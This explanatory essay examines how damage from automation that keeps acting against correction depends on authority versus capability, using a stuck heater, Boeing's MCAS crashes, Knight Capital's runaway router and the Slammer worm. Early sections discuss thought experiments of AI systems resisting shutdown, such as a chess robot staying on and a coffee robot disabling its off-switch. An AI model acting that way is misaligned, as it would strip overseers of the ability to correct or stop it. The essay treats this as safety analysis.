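# How harm from persistent automation scales with authority and with capability

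## What does it mean for harm to scale with authority or with capability?

An automatic system can keep acting after the people responsible for it want it to stop. Engineers have seen this happen in aircraft and on stock exchanges, and AI safety researchers now study it in AI agents, programs that choose and take actions on their own to carry out tasks. It can happen because the system is following a fixed rule on bad input, like a smoke alarm that rings because its detector is dusty, or because the system is pursuing an objective that a shutdown would keep it from achieving.

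The cause affects how much damage to expect. The argument is that with a faulty rule, the damage depends on the system's authority, meaning the actions it has the means to take, while with a frustrated objective, the danger grows with the system's capability, meaning how well it finds and carries out ways to achieve a result.

### A heater with a stuck sensor

One example is a 2-kilowatt electric heater whose thermostat sensor has stuck on "cold". The heater and thermostat form a *feedback loop*, a process that measures something, acts on it, and measures again. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois introduce the idea with a flush toilet, whose tank refills until the water reaches a set level. A system's *actuator* is the part it uses to change the world. The toilet's actuator is its inlet valve, and the heater's is its heating element. A trading program's actuator would be its connection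 to the exchange, and a software agent's would be the commands it can run.

Most household thermostats follow a very simple rule. If $T_m$ is the temperature at the sensor and $T_s$ the setting on the dial, the heater's power is

$$P = \begin{cases} 2\text{ kW} & \text{if } T_m < T_s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a heater's temperature sensor sticks at 5°C, its reading is below any setting the resident is likely to choose, so the 2 kW element stays on. The element gives off its maximum of 2 kW × 24 h = 48 kWh of heat each day, however long the fault lasts. A manufacturer could improve the control software by adding weather forecasts and a detailed model of the house, but the element would still draw 2 kW.

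A limit on heat can still allow a death. In *A Preliminary Analysis of Hyperthermia Deaths Associated with Electric Room/Space Heaters*, a staff study for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, Lee (2019) examined the deaths of four young children in overheated rooms. The heaters appeared to be working normally. One wall thermostat the staff tested cut off, on average, about 60°F (33°C) above its dial setting. Lee also calculated that a 1,500-watt heater can take an 800-cubic-foot bedroom from 61°F (16°C) to 100°F (38°C).

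A room stops warming when it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, and the loss is roughly proportional to the difference in temperature between the room and its surroundings. By that proportion, a 2,000-watt heater would warm the same bedroom to about 113°F (45°C). How much harm that heat does depends on who is in the room, because an adult can open the door but a toddler may not be able to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the corresponding factor in AI deployments "criticality", meaning the importance of the systems or processes with which an AI system interacts.

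### A system that predicts its own shutdown

The heater has no representation of the resident unplugging it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has for years used the example of a robot that, by contrast, would need one, because its objective is to win as many games of chess as possible. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the core of the argument: if "being turned off means that you play no chess", then a robot with that goal should try to stay on. To act on this reasoning, the robot has to predict that someone may unplug it and compare the future in which that happens, which contains no more chess, with the future in which it doesn't. It then has to find an action that makes being unplugged less likely. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses the example to answer roboticists who reassure nervous onlookers with "We can always unplug it!"

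In computer scientist Stuart Russell's household version, retold in the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, a robot sent to fetch coffee disables its own off-switch because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. These thought experiments show what would follow from an objective and a prediction, but not how often real machines have either. Omohundro also allows exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, though he thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems.

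*Mechanical persistence* is continuing or repeating an action despite correction because a fixed rule still triggers it, without representing the correction as an obstacle. Examples are the stuck heater and a lift door that keeps closing on a suitcase. *Resistance to correction* is acting to prevent, delay or undo a correction because the correction would frustrate an objective, as when a child hides the car keys to avoid a dental appointment.

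MCAS, the flight-control software that repeatedly pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX against its pilots' efforts, is in the same category as the lift door. The LessWrong essay *Boeing 737 MAX MCAS as an agent corrigibility failure* treats it as a system that fought its human handlers, but concedes that it "probably would not fight a software update". Corrigibility is the usual term for the opposite of resistance. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), following Soares and co-authors, defines a corrigible system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention".

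Persistence and resistance can look alike from outside, since in both cases the system does not stop. *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers one way to tell them apart. It treats a system as an agent if changing the consequences of its actions would change how it acts. If someone rewired a heater so that turning it on cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, but a person who learned of the rewiring would not.

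By this test, a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) is in general not an agent after training ends, because it no longer adapts, although the process that trained it is one. The frozen policy could still have habits of avoiding being stopped that it acquired from that objective-driven process. Its behaviour might therefore be very different from what people expect when they call it "just a fixed rule", even though that describes its mechanics correctly.

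### What a system can do, may do and can work out

The actions open to a system, the actions its operator has allowed, and the plans it can devise are different things, though people often confuse them. Suppose a homeowner gives a house-sitter a front-door key and a payment card with a limit of £50 a day. These define the sitter's *granted authority*, the set of actions someone has been given the means to take, with their limits in size, rate and number. The owner also asks the sitter to stay out of the study, which has no lock. That request narrows the sitter's *permission*, which is what the operator (here, the owner) has allowed and can be smaller than what is technically possible. A sitter who goes into the study anyway is *overstepping*, whether or not anything gets broken.

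Suppose the car keys hang in the hall and the password to the owner's email account is in a drawer. The sitter wasn't given either but could reach both, and could use the email account to get into other accounts. *Reachable authority* is everything a system could eventually do from its starting point, including through access it finds, copies it makes or other systems it triggers.

Computer security has long needed this distinction. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, take the card game Solitaire as their example. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks, and perhaps save a file. On the widely used operating systems they describe, it runs with all of the user's authority, so it could search the user's email without breaking any of the machine's rules. Authority can also pass through others. If Alice can read a file and sends copies to Bob, then Bob can in effect read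 it too, although the system gives him no access. (Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what the machine lets a program do directly, which is closer to granted authority than to the owner's request about the study.)

Capability is a separate matter. Of two house sitters with the same keys, one may be unable to work the burglar alarm while the other guesses the safe's combination from a birthday card. *Foresight*, which matters for anticipating a shutdown, has two parts: how far ahead a system predicts consequences, and how much weight it gives to later ones. Someone who orders another drink despite knowing how bad the hangover will be predicts the consequences well but gives them little weight.

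Several proposals for governing AI agents depend on separating authority from capability. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that may be able to construct a valid request to a stockbroker but is not authorized to place an order. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades the two on separate scales, and describes a company's data-engineering agent that scored high on capability but was allowed a lower level of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as something developers choose, which need not rise whenever a model improves.

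*Power-seeking* is gaining or keeping control over resources, systems or people because that control is useful for many ends. A neighbour who collects spare keys to every house in the street, with no particular use in mind, is seeking power on a small scale. A *reckless agent* pursues a task with too little regard for side effects or limits, but doesn't seek lasting control. An example is a courier who drives across lawns and through red lights to deliver on time, then hands back the van.

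### The argument and what would refute it

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A fixed rule can do no worse than the worst outcome its outputs can bring about.
2. An objective that a stop would frustrate gives a system a reason to resist, and capability and foresight make that resistance more likely and more effective.
3. The two kinds of system therefore call for different estimates of the worst case.

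An estimate of the heater's potential harm starts with the rating on its element, then considers the room and its occupants. For the chess robot, considering only its arm and board is not enough, because a robot trying to stay on has a reason to look for other means.

The claim about fixed rules is close to true by definition, and it holds for the chess robot too, since nothing can do more than its outputs can bring about. It is useful because someone can work out the limit on harm in advance from the outputs, without knowing how good the rule is. Miller and Shapiro describe a bound of this sort for software. An analyst who knows only how access is arranged can ask whether a program could ever affect a given file, and get either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". But that bound covers only routes that the machine's rules allow, so it no longer applies if a program exploits a flaw in those rules.

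A fixed rule that did far more damage than any estimate based on its outputs would count against the claim. The heater comes close to being an example. If it sets a curtain alight, the fire burns the furniture and the roof timbers, and the heater's 48 kWh a day no longer limits the damage. Strictly, the premise still holds because the heater's output caused the fire, but that output no longer provides an easy estimate of the harm.

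Another kind of counterexample would be a system in which a crude rule could not reach the worst outcome but a better rule using the same outputs could. The heater is not such a system, because its most harmful sequence of outputs is "on" forever, and a broken sensor can produce that by accident. At a command line, most random strings of characters do nothing, but a few would delete a company's records, so skill (or a task that happens to lead that way) affects how close the harm comes to the ceiling. The independence from capability holds for heaters and similar devices, and it has to be shown separately for each new kind of actuator.

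The claim about objectives has two parts, and either could be false without the other. The first is that a frustrated objective gives a system a reason to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents a formal model of a robot and a human who can turn it off. It shows that a robot can have an incentive to let the human decide if it knows that its estimate of what is worth doing may be wrong. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), this result requires that the robot's uncertainty be well calibrated and that the robot treat the human's interventions as reasonably good evidence about its true objective. The result weakens if the human is erratic or the robot is overconfident. The model limits the premise more than it contradicts it, because a well-judged stop would serve this robot's objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that continued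 operation or extra resources could become useful to a system, but that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

The other part of the premise is that resistance grows with capability and foresight. This is an empirical claim, and experiments would cast doubt on it if stronger models, given the same task and the same order to stop, resisted no more often and no more successfully than weaker ones. That could plausibly happen, because a more capable system should also be better at understanding that its operator wants the order obeyed. But *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that an agent is useful on long projects because it does not give up at a setback, and that the same trait turns into resistance when the agent treats a human's intervention as another setback. Experiments are needed to settle which tendency is stronger.

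### Worst case, expected harm and frequency

"Harm scales with capability" is ambiguous because "harm" could mean several things. *Worst-case harm* is the most damage a system could do. *Expected harm* is the average damage, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. *Frequency* is how often incidents happen, whatever their size.

Average harm and the worst single incident can move in opposite directions. A system that fails a hundred times a year at £1,000 each time costs £100,000 in an average year. One that fails once a century at £5 million costs only £50,000 in an average year, but its worst incident is five thousand times as large. A buyer who looked only at averages would choose the second system, which would be foolish if they could not survive a £5 million loss.

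The measures also differ for real heaters. Lee found the four child deaths from overheated rooms in a search that covered more than ten years of reports. He cites Commission estimates that portable and fixed room heaters accounted for about 4,500 structure fires a year over 2013–2015. A more reliable sensor would reduce the expected harm by making stuck heaters rarer, but the 48 kWh would stay the same. Selling ten times as many heaters would lead to more incidents without changing what any one heater can do.

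The argument is strongest about the worst case. Its claim about fixed rules concerns the maximum harm, which doesn't depend on probabilities. Estimating expected harm requires knowing how often sensors stick, how many AI systems have an objective that being stopped would frustrate, and how often anyone tries to stop one, and the premises don't include this information. Someone could therefore accept every step and still believe that ordinary mechanical faults will do most of the damage in any given year. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) addresses a similar uncertainty. It treats AI systems' capabilities and propensities as too poorly understood for policymakers to act on today, and recommends that they start with where a system is deployed, what it can access and what it is permitted to do.

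## How does limited authority cap the damage a faulty control loop can do?

The heater's limit of 48 kWh a day was calculated from its element's rating alone. For most control systems, calculating the limit takes longer because their outputs accumulate and someone is usually trying to undo them.

### From limits on outputs to a limit on harm

Let $x$ stand for the state of everything the system affects. For an aircraft this includes height, speed, pitch and the positions of the control surfaces. At each moment $t$ the system produces an output $u_t$. The next state depends on the present one, on that output, and on $w_t$, which covers everything outside the system, such as gusts of wind and the pilots' own actions:

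$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t).$$

The designers limit the outputs in size, rate and number. Let $U$ be the collection of all output sequences that respect those limits, and $W$ everything the surroundings might plausibly do. A system that starts in state $x_0$ and has time $T$ can then bring about only the states in

$$R = \{\,x_t : u \in U,\; w \in W,\; t \le T\,\}.$$

The reachable set $R$ contains every state the control loop can put the system in. If $h(x)$ is the harm in state $x$, the harm cannot exceed the largest value of $h$ in $R$.

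The formula does not depend on the control software. A program picks a sequence from $U$ based on its sensor readings. A broken sensor or a more capable program can change which sequence is picked, but cannot add one to $U$. As with the heater, better software can make the worst state less likely but not less severe. This reasoning is valid only if the limits hold while the system runs, so it does not cover a process that can expand its own authority.

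For a system that pushes one thing in one direction, the bound is simple. If each command moves the thing by at most $s$, the system can issue $N$ commands, it moves at rate $r$ for a time $T$, and there are $L$ degrees of travel left before a mechanical stop, the total displacement $D$ obeys

$$D \le \min(Ns,\; rT,\; L).$$

If the designers put no limit on $N$, the size $s$ of a single command no longer matters, however small it is, and the displacement depends on how long the system runs and where the stop is.

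### Why half the authority is not half the harm

If a bath's drain removes 12 litres a minute, a tap delivering 10 can run all night without flooding the house. If the tap delivers 13, the bath gains a litre a minute and eventually overflows, ruining the ceiling below. A 30% increase in the tap's authority is enough to cause serious damage where there was none before.

In a control system the operator does the work of the drain. If the system moves something by $s_i$ in cycle $i$ and the operator then moves it back by $c_i$, the displacement after $n$ cycles is

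$$D_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - c_i).$$

Up to some margin $M$, the operator can cope with the displacement by other means, with more effort and attention. Beyond $M$ the operator loses control, and in an aircraft the possible harm jumps to the death of everyone on board. Authority still caps the harm, since the system can't reach any state worse than the crash. But halving a system's authority doesn't necessarily halve the damage it can do. It may make no difference, or it may bring the displacement back under $M$ and remove nearly all of the danger.

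### How far MCAS could move the tail

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on the 737 MAX, shows both the cap and the jump. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explained its purpose in the review that let the aircraft fly again. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. In a few unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall (when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift), these engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS made the column feel heavier by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was active only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

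The loop measured the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, with a vane on the side of the nose. The aircraft has a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. The loop's actuator was the electric motor that turns the stabilizer. According to the FAA, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees per activation at low speed and less at high speed. A full 2.5-degree movement therefore took about 9 seconds.

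Boeing originally set MCAS's limit at 0.6 degrees. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023) reports that the company raised it to 2.5 degrees after low-speed tests revealed problems, because a control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. The paper also reports that the original high-speed function required a second signal, a high g-force, and that the low-speed function did not. MCAS's authority therefore grew about fourfold in the function that had one fewer check. According to the paper, Boeing did not tell the regulator about the change.

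The stabilizer has a full range of 17.1 degrees, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's official account of the first crash. A cockpit scale shows its position in units of one degree, with 0 at full nose-down. The Ethiopian aircraft that crashed in 2019 took off with the scale at 5.6 units, according to the French accident investigators, the BEA, so it had 5.6 degrees of nose-down travel left. If nobody corrected them, activations of 0.6 degrees would use that up on the tenth repetition, and activations of 2.5 degrees would do so on the third.

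### The reset

Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switch also reset the system. If the vane still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS commanded another nose-down movement from the stabilizer's current position. The FAA notes that a trim input "of any duration" was enough to trigger this. This is a clear case of mechanical persistence, because each correction met the condition for another activation. MCAS would have activated only once if the pilot had never touched the switches.

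The pilots' switches also moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. At one point in KNKT's log, eight seconds of nose-up trimming took the stabilizer from 4.67 to 6.27 units, or 0.2 degrees a second. At that speed, a pilot needs more than 12 seconds to undo 9 seconds of MCAS trim.

Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots recover 2 degrees before letting go of the switch. Each cycle then leaves the stabilizer 0.5 degrees further nose-down. A cycle lasts 24 seconds (9 seconds of MCAS, 10 seconds of trimming and the 5-second wait), so ten cycles move the stabilizer 5 degrees in about four minutes. That is less than a third of its full range, but almost all of the 5.6 degrees that the Ethiopian aircraft had to spare.

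The pilots can also raise the nose with the elevator, a smaller hinged surface on the stabilizer, which they move by pulling the column. The elevator gives them the margin $M$, but if the stabilizer is far enough out of position, even a hard pull cannot hold the nose up. On earlier 737 models, pulling back on the column also interrupts nose-down trim. KNKT explains that Boeing had to disable this defence while MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling.

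### Lion Air flight 610

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement angle-of-attack vane on the plane's left side. At one point early in the flight, the left vane read 18 degrees and the right one read −3.

According to KNKT's log, the flaps were fully retracted at 23:22:33 UTC. Automatic trim then drove the stabilizer nose-down for about 10 seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. KNKT does not attribute this movement to MCAS in the log, though the size and timing fit a full activation. The crew extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS from activating, whether or not they knew it. About two minutes later they retracted the flaps, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of the change. MCAS activated at 23:25:27, as soon as the flaps were up. By a count of the log's entries, it did so 26 times before the recording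 ended, the same number reported by AirInsight, an aviation news site.

The captain was flying during the first 21 activations. According to the log, they lasted about 96 seconds in total, enough at 0.27 degrees a second to move the stabilizer 26 degrees, or one and a half times its range. Over the same period the pilots trimmed back for about 125 seconds, enough at 0.2 degrees a second to move it back 25 degrees and nearly cancel the activations. After more than five minutes the scale stood at 5.4 units, less than a degree below its position after the first exchange.

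At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The table lists the remaining activations and, where the log has a figure, how hard the first officer was pulling on the control column.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS nose-down | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim reading (units) | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
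| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 23:31:53 | until the recording ended | – | – | – |

In those 54 seconds, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. A one-second press of the trim switch recovered 0.2 degrees but allowed MCAS to trim nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees more. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and everyone on board died.

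MCAS had the same authority in the last minute as in the previous five. In that minute a pilot undid less of each movement, which was enough to take the aircraft from level flight to a crash. The final readings also bear on the claim that software quality does not enlarge the reachable set. A program designed to destroy the aircraft could not have pushed the stabilizer past 0 units, and a simple rule working from one wrong number had reached 0.3.

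### The same fault, the night before

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening with the same fault and landed safely. The flight recorder data, as the FAA describes them, indicate that the crew followed the runaway stabilizer checklist and used two cutout switches. These cut power to the trim motor, so the software could no longer move the stabilizer, even though the vane's readings were still wrong.

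According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light for the feel of the control column, but left out the stabilizer's behaviour, the stall warning that had been shaking the column, and the switches. The maintenance engineer therefore did not learn how serious the fault was, and the next crew took off with it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists this omission and the reliance on a single vane among the nine contributing factors it takes from the official report.

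The regulator drew some reassurance from the flight that survived and concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out what was happening and deal with it using existing procedures. Nine days after the crash, it ordered airlines to adopt a revised runaway-stabilizer procedure while Boeing worked on the software. The regulator was relying on the operator's $c_i$ to keep the total below $M$.

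### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) published the official account, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). In its comments on the report, the US investigator, the NTSB, attributed the false reading to the loss of the sensor's vane after it struck a foreign object, most likely a bird, and complained that the report had left out its evidence for this. Whatever the cause, the fault differed from Lion Air's miscalibrated sensor but had the same effect on the software.

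This time MCAS activated four times, according to the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The crew opposed it with the column and the electric trim switches, but this became harder and eventually impossible. The engines stayed at take-off thrust throughout. Four full activations would add up to 10 degrees of nose-down trim, nearly twice the 5.6 degrees available at take-off. A crew that undid less than 4.4 degrees would therefore still have reached the nose-down limit.

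The cutout switches disable the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS, which matters more the later a crew uses them. The crew must then correct any stabilizer displacement that has already built up by hand, with a wheel beside the pilot's seat. Curran and colleagues write that in both crashes this wheel eventually would not turn. The EAIB tested the forces on the column and the wheel in a simulator, and the revised checklists for the MAX now include a note that flying more slowly makes the wheel easier to turn. Cutting the power on a nearly level aircraft, as the Denpasar crew did, fully solves the problem, but on a fast aircraft with the stabilizer far out of position it only prevents further movement, and the crew may be unable to undo the existing displacement.

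### A limit calculated for one activation

No movement in KNKT's log of the Lion Air flight exceeds 2.5 degrees, the limit on a single MCAS activation. The mistake was treating that as a limit on what MCAS could do over a whole flight.

KNKT traces the reset to an assumption that crews would use the trim switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral. If they did, every activation would start from the same position, $D_n$ would return to zero after each cycle, and the number of cycles would not matter. Someone assessing the hazard would then only need to show that a crew could handle one activation. But no software enforced the reset, so the aircraft's protection against accumulation depended on pilots trimming as Boeing expected.

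Curran and colleagues say that the safety requirements assumed an undistracted pilot who responds within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots had many distractions. A stall warning shook the control column for most of the flight, the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, a controller was giving them headings, and the first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The pilots also lacked the one message that would have pointed to the vanes. Boeing had meant every MAX to display a warning when the two vanes disagreed, but because of a software error the warning worked only on planes with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing found the error in 2017 and decided that it did not affect safety.

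It would have been sounder to calculate how far MCAS could move the stabilizer if a vane gave wrong readings for the whole flight and the pilots reversed only part of each movement. In that case, MCAS could move it all the way to the stop. The calculation requires only the rate at which MCAS moves the stabilizer, the rule for when MCAS resets, and the stabilizer's range of travel, all of which Boeing had before the aircraft carried passengers.

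### How quickly a pilot had to react

Curran and colleagues tried to measure the point at which a pilot can no longer recover. They built a model of the 737 MAX in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, with versions of the old and new MCAS reconstructed from public documents and a scripted pilot that follows published manuals. To check the model, they ran 225 take-offs and 100 landings, and reproduced the Lion Air flight closely enough that the simulated path overlapped the recorded one. They then fed false angles of attack to the simulated MCAS and varied one factor at a time to find the value at which the aircraft became unrecoverable.

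With the old MCAS, if the pilot took five seconds to react, the aircraft was lost once a false angle-of-attack reading was high enough to trigger the system, at about 17 degrees. A constant error added to the true angle had to reach only 13.9 degrees to cause a loss. When the researchers varied how long the error lasted, the limit was about 40 seconds, by which time MCAS had activated three times. When they varied the pilot's reaction time instead, the limit was 2.8 seconds, just under the three seconds in the safety requirements and well under the four seconds that, according to the researchers, the regulator's own flight handbooks treat as common.

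The paper's bounds are best taken as estimates for a repeating 2.5-degree command and a rather slow pilot. They support the existence of a sharp threshold and suggest that it lay close to ordinary human reaction times. The Lion Air captain survived 21 activations, so some pilots can recover after a third. The simulated pilot also corrects with the hand wheel, at 3.5 turns a second. A degree takes 18 turns, so this is about as fast as the electric switches, though the researchers doubt that anyone could keep it up. In their model, MCAS repeats every 11 seconds as long as the reading stays high. By the official descriptions, however, releasing the electric switch reset it, so hand-cranking should not have set off a second activation. The paper is also wrong to say that the original design had no switch for cutting MCAS off.

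### Repairing the authority

According to the FAA, Boeing's redesign changes what triggers MCAS, how often it can act and how far it can move the stabilizer in total. The software now compares both angle-of-attack vanes and shuts MCAS down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time. On Lion Air 610, they differed by 21 degrees. The comparison makes false activations much rarer, but it would not by itself reduce the harm from one that still occurred, for example because ice had affected both vanes alike.

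The other changes limit what MCAS can do in that case. It can now act only once per episode of high angle of attack, and it can act again only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold. MCAS pauses when a pilot uses the trim switches. Afterwards it can complete only the rest of its original command, so the total stays within 2.5 degrees however often the pilot intervenes. A separate limit tracks how far the stabilizer has moved from its position at the first activation, and disables MCAS before the pilots can no longer counter that movement with the column alone. The regulator does not expect this last limit ever to take effect.

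In the notation above, the new design keeps $D_n$ below $M$ even if every $c_i$ is zero, so the pilots stay in control even if they never touch the trim switches. The original design was safe only if they kept reversing its trim changes. The regulator had asked for this improvement in general terms, requiring that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

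Limiting authority also makes the system less helpful when the sensor is right. Curran and colleagues simulated a pilot who pulls the nose up to 50 degrees and stalls the aircraft. The pilot had 5.6 seconds to begin a recovery with the old MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down, and 3.9 seconds with the new one, which pushes once. They found no crashes from a false reading on one vane with the redesign, but they argue that it gave up too much to achieve this. Their proposal lets MCAS act repeatedly, as before, but checks the vanes against an angle estimated from the aircraft's other instruments. In their simulations, it avoided every crash from false readings and restored the 5.6 seconds.

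A better check on the sensors makes a false activation less likely and keeps MCAS's full benefit in a genuine stall, but if the check failed, MCAS could again drive the stabilizer as far as its motor would take it. Boeing's limits give up some of that benefit but hold even when the check fails. The FAA says that if both vanes were wrong, MCAS could still move the stabilizer only once, by at most 2.5 degrees.

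## When can a process with no goals do more damage than its granted authority suggests?

Even when it malfunctioned, MCAS could move only one stabilizer, and a mechanical stop limited how far the stabilizer could go. Software on a network often has no such limit. A trading program can keep sending orders as long as the exchange accepts them. A program that copies itself gains another set of outputs with every copy, and a program that works among other automatic systems can trigger them. A simple fixed rule can then do far more damage than anyone would guess from one of its outputs.

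### An order router with no limit on number

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's systems and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the router cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a routing function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's program and did not retest Power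 Peg, which no longer had the count it needed to stop sending orders.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, those seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to the router.

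Only 212 parent orders went through the faulty code. The router sent millions of child orders from them, which produced 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is almost 1,500 executions a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

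Knight's staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Those servers still had the old code, so flagged orders now triggered Power Peg on them too. The correction caused more of the behaviour it was meant to stop, as with the trim switches on the 737 MAX.

In the notation used for MCAS, the size $s$ of each trade was small, but nothing limited the number $N$. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The firm also had no overall capital threshold that would stop the router automatically. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened, gave no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened,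 Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Knight's final positions totaled $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the account's $2 million limit. They grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $2 million limit that blocked orders would have stopped the router within seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final positions, and the same rate on $2 million would have meant a loss of $140,000. The actual loss would have been higher, because orders already on their way to the exchanges would still have gone through, but even a $200 million position would have cost about $14 million at that rate. A rule in force since 2011 required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013)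 brought under it.

### A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds

Knight's router never ran on more than eight servers, but if a program can copy itself, limiting what each copy can do does little to limit what all the copies can do together.

Slammer was a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help. It appeared just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed its growth from the traffic that reached networks they were monitoring. They estimated that in the first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. If $N_0$ machines carry the worm at the start, the number after $t$ seconds is

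$$N(t) = N_0 \, 2^{t/8.5}.$$

The number of infected machines doubles about seven times a minute, growing by a factor of $2^{60/8.5} \approx 133$. The one-second uncertainty in the doubling time puts this factor anywhere from 80 to 256. One infected machine would become 133 after a minute and about 17,800 after two. After three minutes the formula gives 2.4 million, far more than the worm reached. Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected machines and regarded this as a minimum.

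Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic had used up much of the bandwidth. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. Network operators reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. This relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The only human measure that could have lowered the total was the patch Microsoft had released six months earlier.

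Code Red, a worm released in 2001, spread more slowly than Slammer but infected more machines. It took about 37 minutes to double and reached more than 359,000 machines. The number of vulnerable machines limited how far each worm could spread, while the doubling time determined how long people had to intervene before it reached that limit.

Slammer had no destructive payload, so all the harm came from congestion and disabled database servers. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and the loss of data-entry terminals at the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. One copy could usually generate enough traffic to cut off the site it was on, but it took tens of thousands of copies to disrupt airlines and banks.

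Slammer did this with a 376-byte program, about the size of 60 words of English. It had no model of the people trying to stop it and no central switch, so unplugging one machine left the others running. Slammer differs from a stuck thermostat because somebody released it and presumably wanted it to spread. But it was still a fixed program, and its reach came from the number of machines that could run it.

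### A selling program among other programs

Knight's router and Slammer had no limit on how much they could do. A program that stays within a firm limit can also do much more damage than the limit suggests, because other programs react to it.

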